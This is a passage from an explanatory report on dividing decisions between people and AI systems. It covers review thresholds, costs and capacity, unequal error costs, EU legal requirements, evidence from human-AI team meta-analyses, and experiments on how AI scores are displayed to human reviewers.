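where V′(m) is the slope of V at m. This is the tangent, the straight line that touches V at m. When people see the score, the designer compares the AI's accuracy with the curve; when they don't, the designer compares it with the tangent. A convex curve never drops below its tangents, so people keep a range that is no wider than before.

We can check this against the published thresholds. V rises from 0.62 at a score of 0.50 to 0.67 at 0.65, a slope of about one third. The tangent at 0.57 is roughly 0.64 + (θ − 0.57)/3, which crosses the AI's line at scores of about 0.41 and 0.675. Because V is nearly straight over this range, hiding the score lowers predicted accuracy by only 0.3 points.

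The tangent also explains why, with the score hidden, the best cut-off is 0.58, well below 0.67, if the AI may label statements true but never false. People still judge all the low-scored statements, so the average assessment in their pool is below one half, where V slopes downwards. Adding statements with an assessment of 0.6 would move the average towards the bottom of the curve, where people are least accurate.

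### Charging for people's time

So far, human review has been free. Let c be the cost of one review, measured in correct decisions. If a review costs $2 and a wrong decision costs $40, c is 0.05, and a person should decide only if

V(x) − c > max{x, 1 − x}.

In the worked example, suppose a review is worth a person's time only if it raises expected accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. The range of AI confidence in which people decide then narrows from 0.33–0.75 to 0.40–0.64. The 0.7 group goes to the AI because people are only 2 points more accurate there. People review 20% of cases instead of 40%, and overall accuracy drops only from 76.8% to 76.4%. In the 0.7 group, it took 50 reviews to gain one correct decision, compared with about eight in the 0.5 group.

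Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a similar rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. If an error costs L, a review costs c in the same currency, and a field is still wrong after review with probability r, review is worthwhile when the AI's probability of being right is below

1 − r − c/L.

Suppose r is 2% and a review costs $1. If a wrong payment amount costs $500, a person should check every amount on which the AI is less than 97.8% confident. If a wrong item description costs $5, the cut-off is 78%. A single threshold for the whole document would send too many descriptions to review or let too many wrong amounts through.

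The formula treats people's error rate, r, as a constant. If their accuracy depends on the AI's score, using their average error rate can send some cases to whichever of the person or the AI is less accurate. In the worked example, people who see the scores are wrong on 26.8% of all cases. If reviews are free, putting this average into the formula would send people every case on which the AI is less than 73.2% confident. That includes the 0.3 group, on which people are less accurate than the AI, so overall accuracy would be 76.4% instead of 76.8%.

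It is often hard to put a value on avoiding an error, particularly in medicine. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment with 227 professional radiologists and calculated the best division of work between radiologists and AI for a range of values. A hospital can see how the division changes with the value it places on a better diagnosis relative to an hour of a radiologist's time.

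### Limited reviewer capacity

If people can review only a fixed share of cases, the designer should start with the cases where a person adds the most accuracy and stop when capacity runs out or a person no longer adds any. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, prove that the best policy gives people the cases on which the AI's expected loss exceeds theirs by more than some cut-off, which is never below zero. The cut-off works like the review cost c, except that the capacity limit determines it.

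The table shows accuracy in the worked example as people review more cases, adding the most useful remaining group each time. The last column shows what the accuracy would be if reviewers never made mistakes.

| Share reviewed | Group added | Accuracy with V | Accuracy with perfect reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 74.0% | 74% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 76.4% | 84% |
| 40% | 0.7 | 76.8% | 90% |
| 60% | 0.3 | 76.4% | 96% |
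| 80% | 0.9 | 75.2% | 98% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 73.2% | 100% |

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) assumes perfect reviewers. Reviewing a case with score x then adds min{x, 1 − x}, the AI's chance of being wrong, to expected accuracy, so people should take the cases closest to 0.5, equally on both sides. More review always helps, although each additional group adds no more than the one before. With the estimated V instead, the 0.7 group is worth reviewing and the 0.3 group isn't, though both are equally far from 0.5. Reviewing more than 40% of cases lowers accuracy, so a designer should not assign the remaining cases to spare reviewers.

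A limit on the average share of cases handed to people can also hide overloads. On one fraud-detection dataset, *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) reports an average review workload of 46.0% of incoming events. A team able to review 50% would still have been overloaded in 40.8% of the periods observed across repeated runs.

If cases can wait in a queue, the delay a review adds depends on how long the queue is. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study a language model that can pass questions to experts, who are assumed to always answer correctly. Under the best policy, the threshold for passing on a question accounts for the expert's time and the additional waiting the hand-off causes, so it depends on the current backlog.

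For a rough idea of the effect, suppose in the worked example that reviewers finish one case every two minutes and that each minute a case waits costs 0.001 correct decisions. The tenth case in the queue takes about 20 minutes to clear, at a cost of 0.02, which cancels the gain from reviewing the 0.7 group. The sixtieth takes two hours, at a cost of 0.12, which cancels the gain even for the 0.5 group. The AI should then decide everything until the queue shortens. (Counting the delay to later cases as well would make the designer stop sending cases sooner.)

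Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, prove for a similar model that the risk threshold for sending a case to a person should rise with the backlog. They also prove that the threshold should fall when the AI becomes less reliable, even though lowering it lengthens the queue.

### When one kind of error is worse

Accuracy weights all errors equally. Suppose instead that a false "yes" has a loss of F and a missed "yes" has a loss of M. If x is the probability that "yes" is correct, automating "yes" has an expected loss of (1 − x)F, and automating "no" has an expected loss of xM. The AI should therefore answer "yes" when x is above F/(F + M), which is 0.5 only if the two losses are equal.

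*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies this rule to kidneys from deceased donors. The AI estimates the probability that a kidney should stay in the normal allocation sequence. If wrongly removing a kidney from the sequence is half as harmful as wrongly keeping it there, the AI should keep it there only when that probability is at least 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds.

For people, V(x) is no longer enough, because it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. The designer needs separate curves: V₁(x), people's accuracy on cases where the right answer is "yes", and V₀(x), their accuracy where it is "no". Together they give the original curve, V(x) = xV₁(x) + (1 − x)V₀(x). The expected cost of using a person is

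xM(1 − V₁(x)) + (1 − x)F(1 − V₀(x)),

and a person should decide when this is lower than both (1 − x)F and xM.

Take 100 cases with a score of 0.5, and let a missed "yes" cost 2 and a false "yes" cost 1. Two teams of reviewers are each right on 62 of the 100 cases:

| Who decides | Missed "yes" | False "yes" | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, always answering "yes" | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Team A | 10 | 28 | 48 |
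| Team B | 28 | 10 | 66 |

The designer should give these cases to Team A but not to Team B, although both have the same V(0.5).

The designer can estimate the two curves without a new experiment by splitting the existing judgements by the right answer and fitting a curve to each part. But some parts will be small. At a score of 0.9, only one case in ten is a true "no", so the designer needs 1,000 judgements at that score to get 100 for estimating V₀(0.9). The designer must also check convexity again, now for the negative of the expected cost, before concluding that people should see the exact score.

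The weight people give to each kind of error also affects the curves. Agarwal and colleagues' radiology study models a doctor who answers "yes" when the odds of disease exceed the weight the doctor gives a false positive divided by the weight given to a false negative. If doctors give missed disease less weight than their hospital does, they will miss more cases than the hospital would like, even if they judge the probabilities perfectly. The fact-checkers earned the same amount for correctly identifying a true statement as a false one. If calling a true statement false had cost them twice as much as calling a false one true, they would probably have answered "true" more often, raising V₁ and lowering V₀. The designer should therefore estimate both curves under the incentives that will apply in practice.

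Breast screening is an extreme example of unequal costs, because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary follow-up. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, used 114,229 mammograms to study how to choose a "rule-out" threshold, a risk score below which the AI clears a scan without a radiologist. In the notation above, and with a review cost of c, the AI should clear a scan when

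xM·V₁(x) < c + (1 − x)F(1 − V₀(x)).

The left-hand side is the expected benefit of the cancers a radiologist would catch. The right-hand side is the radiologist's time plus the expected harm from false alarms. Suppose a missed cancer counts 100 times as much as a false alarm, the time for a review counts a tenth as much as a false alarm, and radiologists correctly identify 85% of scans with cancer and 90% of those without. The AI should then clear only scans with a cancer risk below about 0.24%. If it had to decide every scan alone, it would clear those with a risk below about 1%.

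## The case for a person deciding every case with the score in view

If a hospital lets an AI clear low-risk mammograms, no radiologist looks at them. Under full review with the score shown, a radiologist decides every case after seeing the AI's score. The main argument for this policy is that extra information can't hurt someone who weighs it correctly. If reviewers weighed the score correctly, automating a case could never raise accuracy, and hiding the score could raise it only if seeing the score made reviewers work less.

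### Why information cannot hurt a rational decision-maker

Take all the cases with a score of x. Let s stand for everything else the person knows about a case, and let p be the probability of "yes" given both x and s. The person answers "yes" if p is above one half and "no" if it is below, and so is right with probability max{p, 1 − p}. Averaging over the cases with score x gives

V(x) = E[max{p, 1 − p} | x] ≥ max{E[p | x], 1 − E[p | x]} = max{x, 1 − x}.

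The inequality holds because max{p, 1 − p} is never smaller than p or 1 − p, so its average can't be smaller than the average of either. The last step follows from calibration, because a share x of these cases are "yes" and p must therefore average x.

In the earlier web-search example, where the score was 0.7, p is 0.2 for statements with a contradiction and about 0.91 for the rest. The average p is still 0.7, but the person is right 88% of the time.

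Seeing the score can't lower accuracy either, by the same argument with x and s swapped. Someone who knows only s, and gives "yes" a probability of q, is right with probability max{q, 1 − q}. Seeing the score splits q into several values of p that average q, so the same inequality applies.

The argument makes four assumptions:

- The score is calibrated, and the person knows it.
- The person knows how x and s relate to each other and to the right answer. The two need not be independent, but the person must know how far they overlap. (Correlation neglect, the mistake that Amin and colleagues model, breaks this assumption.)
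- The person and the designer both want as many right answers as possible. Doctors who give missed disease less weight than their hospital does break this assumption.
- For the comparison with a hidden score, the person has the same s either way.

The last assumption can fail even when people are rational, because searching for answers takes effort. Suppose that people who can't see the score search the web and get 90 of 100 statements right. When they see a score of 0.85, they decide that a few more right answers aren't worth the search, so they copy the AI and get 85 right. They still match the AI, so V(x) ≥ max{x, 1 − x} still holds, but they were more accurate without the score.

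The proof also doesn't show how much accuracy a rational person adds, which may be none when the AI is confident. In the web-search example, a contradiction is about 9.3 times as common for false statements as for true ones. At a score of 0.95, the odds start at 19 to 1, and a contradiction lowers them only to about 2 to 1, so the best answer is still "true". If the search works equally well at every score, it never changes the best answer when the score is above about 0.90 or below about 0.18. On those cases, even a perfect reasoner would be exactly as accurate as the AI, so the designer should automate them if reviews cost anything. Accuracy alone justifies reviewing *every* case only if reviews are free or reviewers sometimes find evidence strong enough to overturn the AI's most confident answers.

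The proof sets a lower bound on V(x), so if a measured curve falls below that bound, at least one of the proof's assumptions is false. The fact-checkers' curve falls below it where the AI is confident, and Agarwal and colleagues attribute at least 7.7% of the fact-checkers' errors to how they weighed the evidence. Professionals can also misweigh evidence. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes an abstract reporting that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own.

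In the fact-checking data, though, the predicted gain from switching to the best form of selective automation was only about one statement in 60. A designer with other reasons for wanting a person to decide might forgo that gain.

### Private information, responsibility and appeal

V(x) already includes the usual benefit of people's private information, so that information is a separate argument for full review only when something happens that the past data don't cover. For example, a loan officer may have heard that the town's largest employer closed yesterday, while the AI is still scoring applicants on last year's records.

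Having a person decide every case can protect against unexpected changes that make the AI less accurate. Suppose that at a score of 0.95 the AI is normally right 95 times in 100 and reviewers 93 times, but after such a change the AI is right 60 times and reviewers 80. Reviewing everything loses 2 correct decisions per 100 in normal times and gains 20 after the change, so it increases the total number of correct decisions only if more than one case in eleven comes from an abnormal period. Checking a random sample of automated cases would reveal the drop in accuracy with much less reviewing, though only after the AI had made some mistakes.

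Some mistakes are also much worse than others. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) point out that people may be worth keeping even where the AI is more accurate on average, if they prevent rare but very harmful errors. A designer can allow for this by giving those errors more weight when setting the thresholds. Such errors are a reason to review every case only if they can occur at any score and reviewers catch them.

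Responsibility is harder to express as a threshold. When a bank turns down a loan, the applicant may want to know who decided, supply facts missing from the file and ask the bank to reconsider. Agarwal and colleagues accept that society may prefer people to make the final decision in some settings, so they calculate the best policy without automation.

A bank could instead automate its decisions and have a person hear every appeal. This works reasonably well for loans, because applicants know when they have been refused, but badly for cancer screening, where a patient whose tumour the AI missed has no reason to appeal. On the other hand, a reviewer who has less than a minute per case and copies the AI takes responsibility for a decision they didn't really make.

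### What EU law requires in December 2026

Some organisations can't choose freely because the law requires human involvement. Two EU rules are especially relevant, but neither imposes a general duty to have a person review every case.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to have automated processing alone make decisions about them that have legal or similarly significant effects. This can cover refusing someone a loan, but not labelling a statement about a river as true. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore rules out selective automation for some decisions,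 and for others requires human intervention only on request.

The European Commission has proposed changing this rule, Article 22, which EDRi (2026), a digital-rights campaign group, describes as a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early compromise draft among the member states dropped the proposal to weaken Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the package now goes into negotiations between the EU institutions, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

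Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it in any particular situation and stop it. Under this wording, an organisation could let the AI decide cases in which it is confident, provided that staff can monitor and reverse those decisions.

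Only one part of Article 14 requires people to check every result before anyone acts on it. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

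Article 14 also says that overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It does not mention relying too little on the output, which was the fact-checkers' main problem. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and neglects other causes of automation bias: the system's design and the context in which people use it. A legal duty to involve a person therefore doesn't ensure that the person will improve the decision.

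### The record of human-AI teams

A reviewer who saw a calibrated AI score and weighed the evidence correctly would never do worse on average than the AI alone. Experiments have often found that reviewers who see the score do worse than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis covers 106 experiments, from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments gave 370 separate results. To compare results across tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

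| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| … in tasks where people choose from set options | −0.27 |
| … in tasks where people create content | +0.19 |
| … where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| … where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

The 95% interval for the overall loss runs from −0.39 to −0.07. The gain in creative tasks was not statistically significant, but the difference between creative and decision tasks was.

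In one experiment in the collection, whether the team beat the AI alone depended on who was better at the task. The experiment used the same interface and kind of participants for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team scored 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. On bird photographs, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI.

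The comparison is slightly unfair to teams, because the higher of the person's and the AI's scores may be partly due to luck. If the two are equally good and each average has an independent standard error of 2 points, the higher score will be about 1.1 points too high on average. That can matter when the scores are close, but it can't explain the result for hotel reviews, where the AI led people by 18 points.

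Most of those studies predate the widespread use of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of generative AI that AI agents keep up to date by finding new papers, deciding which qualify and extracting the results. By 26 October 2026 it included 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier collection. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, allowed a comparison with the AI alone, and in these the teams did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20.

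The agents can make mistakes, but a second AI from a different model family checked the results extracted from 30 papers and found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size. A bigger limitation is that the outcomes include speed and creative quality, so −0.35 is not an estimate for yes-or-no decisions alone. The difference from the 2024 figure is also too uncertain to show that teams have become worse.

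If an organisation must have a person decide, the relevant comparison is between people with AI help and people without it, and both meta-analyses favour giving the help. In the fact-checking experiment, people were 3.5 points more accurate when they saw the score than when it was hidden. The losses matter to organisations that could let the AI decide.

### Were the collaborations badly designed?

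Defenders of full review can reply that these averages combine good collaborations with bad ones. Results varied widely when the 2024 meta-analysis compared teams with the better of the person or the AI working alone, and about 98% of that variation came from something other than sampling error. An average loss therefore doesn't show that a well-designed team would lose, and in the bird task the team won by a wide margin.

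But the reply supports full review less strongly than it supports collaboration in general. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is close to the policy the reply is meant to defend. Adding the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and the AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to support much of a conclusion.

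In the 2026 results, dividing the work was also associated with better team performance (p = 0.031). This evidence is weak because the analysis tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. If the link is real, it favours giving some work to the AI alone. Vaccaro similarly said in MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) that some tasks are better left solely to people and others solely to AI.

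The reply applies less well to the fact-checking experiment, which had many of the features a defender would ask for, including calibrated scores, pay for accuracy and feedback after every statement. Participants still did worse than the AI when it was confident. Agarwal and colleagues did not train participants to give the score the right weight, so better results may be possible.

For now, full review has the strongest support on tasks that people do better than the AI, and such tasks become rarer as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues predict that, with GPT-5.6 Sol searching the web, accuracy would be 83.0% if people saw the score and decided every statement, and 86.4% if the AI decided them all.

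## The case for hiding or simplifying the score

When a person must make every decision, the designer can still choose what that person sees. If people misuse a precise score, they might be more accurate with a simpler score or none at all.

Simplifying the score can help only if people make mistakes with the exact score or stop working when they see it, and if preventing these problems is worth more than the lost information. In terms of the human accuracy curve, either V must bend downwards somewhere or people's accuracy must depend on more than the number they see.

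### How a vaguer score can correct a decision

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose showing only whether the score is above or below a cut-off, instead of the exact score.

Suppose an AI gives a loan applicant a 60% chance of repaying. A loan officer reads the same application and privately puts the chance at 40%. The AI has already used everything the officer read, so the right estimate is 60% and the officer should approve the loan. But the officer trusts their own reading too much, giving it a weight of 0.6 and the AI's score a weight of only 0.4:

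0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 60% = 48%.

The officer refuses the loan. If the screen instead shows only "above 50%", and the officer knows that applicants with this message have an average score of 80%, the officer's estimate rises to 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 80% = 56%, and the applicant gets the loan. If the AI's score had been 95%, the officer would have approved the loan either way, with an estimate of 62% from the exact score or 56% from the message. Showing this message, which is true of both applicants, corrects the first decision without changing the second.

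Pooling can also make decisions worse. If the officer's own estimate is 25%, an exact score of 95% raises it to 53% and the officer approves, while the message raises it only to 47% and the officer refuses. With these weights, replacing the exact score with the message adds approvals for 60% applicants whom the officer privately puts between about 30% and 43%, but removes approvals for 95% applicants whom the officer puts between 20% and 30%. Each added approval raises the chance of a right decision from 40% to 60%, while each lost approval lowers it from 95% to 5%. The message therefore improves accuracy only if it adds more than four and a half times as many approvals as it removes. That is plausible when the officer and the AI read the same application, because the officer will rarely put an applicant with a score of 95% as low as 25%.

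Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the designer knew the person's own estimate in each case, some message with only two possible values would always beat the exact score for a person who misweighs evidence. For the officer with an estimate of 25%, for example, a cut-off of 80% would work if applicants above it had an average score of 90%, because learning that an applicant was above the cut-off would raise the officer's estimate to 51%.

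Designers rarely know people's private estimates. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that without them, the best single cut-off is usually close to the score at which the AI alone would change its answer. That score is 50% if both kinds of error are equally bad, and 80% if a default costs four times as much as a good loan earns. The approximation works well when moving the cut-off slightly has little effect on who follows the message and the cases in which people follow it resemble cases in general.

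### The experiment with loan specialists

In October and November 2024, Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this with 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each judged ten practice applications and then ten under each of five conditions, in random order. They earned 10 cents each time they approved a loan that the borrower had repaid on time or refused one that the borrower had not.

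The applications came from the lender Home Credit. The specialists saw the main facts, such as the applicant's income, time in their current job and credit scores. The AI was trained on about 300,000 past applications and had access to everything the specialists saw, which the instructions made clear.

| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions | Difference from the 50% message, adjusted for the application |
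|---|---|---|
| Whether the score was above 50% | 73.8% | |
| The exact score | 69.8% | −2.9 points |
| Whether the score was above 30% | 68.8% | −4.0 points |
| No score | 67.8% | −5.7 points |
| Whether the score was above 70% | 66.6% | −5.8 points |

The 50% message beat the exact score by 4 points and no score by 6. With 1,490 decisions per condition, the 95% interval for the 4-point gain runs from about 0.7 to 7.3 points. The specialists judged different applications under different conditions, and adjusting for this lowers the gain to 2.9 points, with an interval from about 0.2 to 5.6. Both intervals are above zero, so it is fairly clear that the message helped more than the exact score, but they are too wide to show by how much.

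Those intervals may also be too narrow. The standard errors are about what 1,490 independent decisions per condition would give, but some specialists seem to have gained more from the message than others. Men were 4.8 points more accurate with the 50% message than with the exact score, and women 1.4 points.

The cut-offs of 30% and 70% did no better than the exact score, so vagueness alone doesn't explain the improvement. A message of "below 70%" covers both applicants at 60%, who should get a loan, and applicants at 10%, who shouldn't. Dreyfuss and Hoong predicted before the experiment that 50% would be the best of the three cut-offs.

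The 50% message helped mainly by stopping specialists from refusing applicants who would repay, especially when the specialists were unsure. On average, specialists followed the message if their own estimate was between about 40% and 90%, and otherwise went with their own view. They took about 43 seconds per application, 7% less than with the exact score (p = 0.042).

Letting people choose their own display may not work as well. At the end of the experiment, 69 specialists chose the exact score for further cases, 45 chose a two-way message and 35 chose no AI. Half of those who had done best with a two-way message chose the exact score. Dreyfuss and Hoong used a statistical model to predict that choosing a cut-off for each specialist based on their past decisions would add another 2.5 points, with 45% of specialists moving to a cut-off of 30% or 70%. They had not yet tested this prediction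 on new decisions.

Even with the best message, the specialists were much less accurate than the AI, which alone would have been right on 82% of the applications. The experiment therefore supports a two-way message only for lenders that must have a person decide.

### Why the fact-checkers gained nothing

Agarwal and colleagues tested a similar design with three bands. A designer could label such bands "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", or colour them red, yellow and green, but the study showed fact-checkers each band's average as a plain probability to avoid effects of wording or colour. Several tools that assess defendants before trial already report risk in a few coarse levels.

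Judging by the accuracy curve, this design should lose almost no accuracy compared with exact scores, because V is close to three straight lines joined end to end. When Agarwal and colleagues tried it, accuracy was 72.5%, against 72.3% with exact scores, a difference well within chance. People also spent as long on each statement and used outside sources about as often. The three bands did not produce the gain in accuracy or the saving in time that the loan specialists got from the 50% message.

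The most likely reason is that the fact-checkers could search the web and the AI couldn't, so they sometimes had good reason to disagree with it, while the loan specialists knew nothing that the AI didn't. When the fact-checkers worked without the AI's score, their assessments correlated with the AI's at only 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones. Dreyfuss and Hoong found that, once the AI's score was known, the loan specialists' own estimates did not help predict who would repay.

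If people know nothing the AI doesn't, overruling its likelier answer always lowers expected accuracy, so a designer who wants accurate decisions mostly wants people to agree with the AI. In Agarwal and colleagues' calculation, a two-way signal was the better choice for such a designer in fact-checking too.

Shared information also makes the accuracy curve less reliable for predicting the effect of a vague message, because people's accuracy then depends on which assessments the number combines. Agarwal and colleagues give an extreme case in which a person privately knows exactly what the AI knows. If the AI's assessment is 0.5, the person is right half the time. But if the screen shows 0.5 for a pool in which half the assessments are 0 and half are 1, the person can tell which is which and is always right. The loan specialists' case was milder. The application gave them some idea of whether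 "above 50%" meant 55% or 95%, so they lost less from the vagueness than the curve would suggest.

Other differences between the experiments may matter. The specialists were professionals, and they saw a message beginning with "Yes" or "No", which reads like a recommendation. The fact-checkers saw a neutral number. Neither experiment tested the other's format, so we can't tell how much of the 4 points came from the wording.

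A designer can check whether people's estimates add information to the AI's score by asking for them before showing the score. If cases with the same score have the same outcomes whether the estimates are high or low, a two-way message is worth trying. If the estimates still help predict the outcome, the message may push people to follow the AI when they have good reason not to.

### Withholding the score to keep people working

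Another reason to show less is that people may look for less evidence of their own once they have seen the AI's assessment, an effect called effort crowd-out. Agarwal and colleagues cite Dell'Acqua's *Falling asleep at the wheel* (2022), a field experiment in which more precise AI assessments reduced recruiters' effort by nearly 40%, and accuracy was higher with a less precise AI.

Showing the score has to reduce people's effort a lot before it makes them less accurate overall. Suppose people who can't see the score work carefully and get 80 of 100 cases right. When they can see it, some still work carefully and get 84 right, while the rest copy the AI and get 75. Showing the score then lowers average accuracy only if more than four in nine people copy. In the fact-checking experiment, showing exact scores reduced the three measures of effort by only 9–11%, and people were still more accurate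 with the score than without it.

Hiding every score also throws away the AI's help where people need it most. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, study selective disclosure, in which the system decides for each case whether to show the person extra information, such as an AI's prediction. The value of showing it is

people's error rate without the information − their error rate with it.

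If the designer can show the information in only a limited share of cases, the best policy is to show it where this value is largest and never where the value is negative.

For example, in the fact-checking results, telling people a band's average raised accuracy by 12 points in the lowest band and 4 in the highest, compared with telling them nothing about the statement. In the middle band, the accuracy curve predicts no gain. A designer who could show only some scores should therefore start with the low ones, and would lose little by leaving out the middle ones. But people might work out that a blank screen means "uncertain". Giacchetta and colleagues avoid this problem with a policy that chooses cases using only facts the person can already see, so the person learns nothing new from a blank screen.

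To estimate the value of showing the information, Giacchetta and colleagues need different people to judge the same case, some with the information and some without it. Errors in the estimates can make the policy worse than never showing the information, but the researchers prove a limit on how much worse. If the typical (root-mean-square) error is 4 percentage points and the policy shows the information in a quarter of cases, the policy can add at most √0.25 × 4 = 2 percentage points to the error rate.

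Selective disclosure beat both always showing the information and never showing it on benchmark datasets. Giacchetta and colleagues also ran two studies comparing their policy with letting participants choose when to see the information. The policy could improve results, but its advantage varied between tasks, possibly because people follow advice less when it appears automatically than when they ask for it.

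### Exaggerating the score

If people give the AI too little weight, a designer could compensate by overstating its confidence. Showing 70% to the loan officer who refused the 60% applicant would have raised the officer's estimate to 52%, and the officer would have approved the loan. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) cites work by Vodrahalli and others (2022) in which people sometimes made better decisions with uncalibrated scores than with calibrated ones.

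The benefit may not last. Agarwal and colleagues used the fact-checking data to work out what would be done by a naive designer, who assumes that people will always react to a displayed number as if it were honest. This designer would show 1 for every assessment of 0.75 or more and 0 for every one of 0.32 or less. People who see a 0 or a 1 nearly always copy it, so the designer would expect 74.7% accuracy, close to the 75.1% predicted for selective automation with the score shown.

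Once people learn what the displayed numbers mean, predicted accuracy falls to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% for honest scores. The exaggerated display is then a coarse score with a misleading label, because people know that "1" means anything from 0.75 upwards but can't tell a 0.76 from a 0.99.

People who get feedback would quickly learn that the displayed confidence is exaggerated. If 85% of the statements shown as certainly true really are true, someone who sees the right answers has a 96% chance of seeing at least one false statement among the first 20. The exaggeration could work for much longer in jobs where people seldom find out whether they were right. But people in those jobs would also be slow to notice if the AI became less accurate, and they would be following it more closely than its real confidence justified.

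Dreyfuss and Hoong avoid deceptive designs because manipulation can erode trust and discourage people from using the AI. Exaggerating the score would also be hard to reconcile with the AI Act's coming requirement that overseers be able to interpret a high-risk system's output.

### Adjusting the score to the person's own confidence

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez argue that a calibrated score can mislead even a sensible user. Most people assume that if the AI becomes more confident in "true", and they don't become less so, "true" should look more likely. Calibration guarantees this only on average over all the people and cases with a given score. In the following invented example, a person and an AI judge 200 statements:

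| | AI assessment 0.4 | AI assessment 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Person leans towards "false" | 24 of 40 are true | 24 of 60 are true |
| Person leans towards "true" | 16 of 60 are true | 36 of 40 are true |

The AI is calibrated, since 40 of the 100 statements it scores at 0.4 are true, as are 60 of the 100 it scores at 0.6. The person's leanings are slightly informative, because 52% of the statements they lean towards calling true are true, against 48% of those they doubt. But among the statements they doubt, those with the higher AI score are true less often. Choosing the best answer for each of the four combinations of AI score and human leaning gives 140 correct decisions out of 200. Someone who never switches from "true" to "false" as the AI's score rises can get at most 132.

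Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a score human-aligned if this kind of reversal doesn't occur. To align the score, the system first asks for the person's confidence, then calibrates the AI's score separately for each level of that confidence. In the example, the displayed scores would become 0.60 and 0.40 for statements that the person doubts, and 0.27 and 0.90 for the others. Anyone who answered "true" whenever the displayed score was above one half would then get all 140 right. The method needs labelled cases at every combination of the person's confidence and the AI's, so it takes far more data than ordinary calibration.

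Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez took their first evidence from existing data on four tasks, including spotting sarcasm and recognising cities in photographs. People with AI help outperformed the AI alone only on the city photographs, where the scores were also closest to being aligned. The four tasks differ in many other ways, so the results can't show that alignment was the cause, and the researchers advise caution.

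A later experiment, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025), used a card game with 703 participants to change alignment directly. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the whole pile was red or black, and said how confident they were. They then saw the AI's probability of red and could change their answer.

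The AI was calibrated by design, because for every probability it gave, participants were given one pile with a higher share of red cards and another with a share lower by the same amount. In the least aligned group, the game tended to show too few red cards from the redder pile and too many from the blacker one, so participants' own impressions were misleading. Of two other groups, one saw a fair sample and the other saw a sample biased the opposite way. The AI's scores were better aligned with people's own confidence in both.

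When participants' first guess was not the best one available, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best one at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group. But the groups had seen different cards, and a designer usually can't change the evidence that people see.

A fourth group better shows what a designer could achieve. They saw the same selection of cards as the least aligned group, but with AI scores adjusted to their stated confidence, using data from 302 other people. Red was sometimes more likely when the participant and the AI were both less confident in it, and the adjustment lowered the largest such reversal from 0.20 to 0.12. Participants also chose the best final guess about 2 points more often. The evidence for that gain was strong when their first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong.

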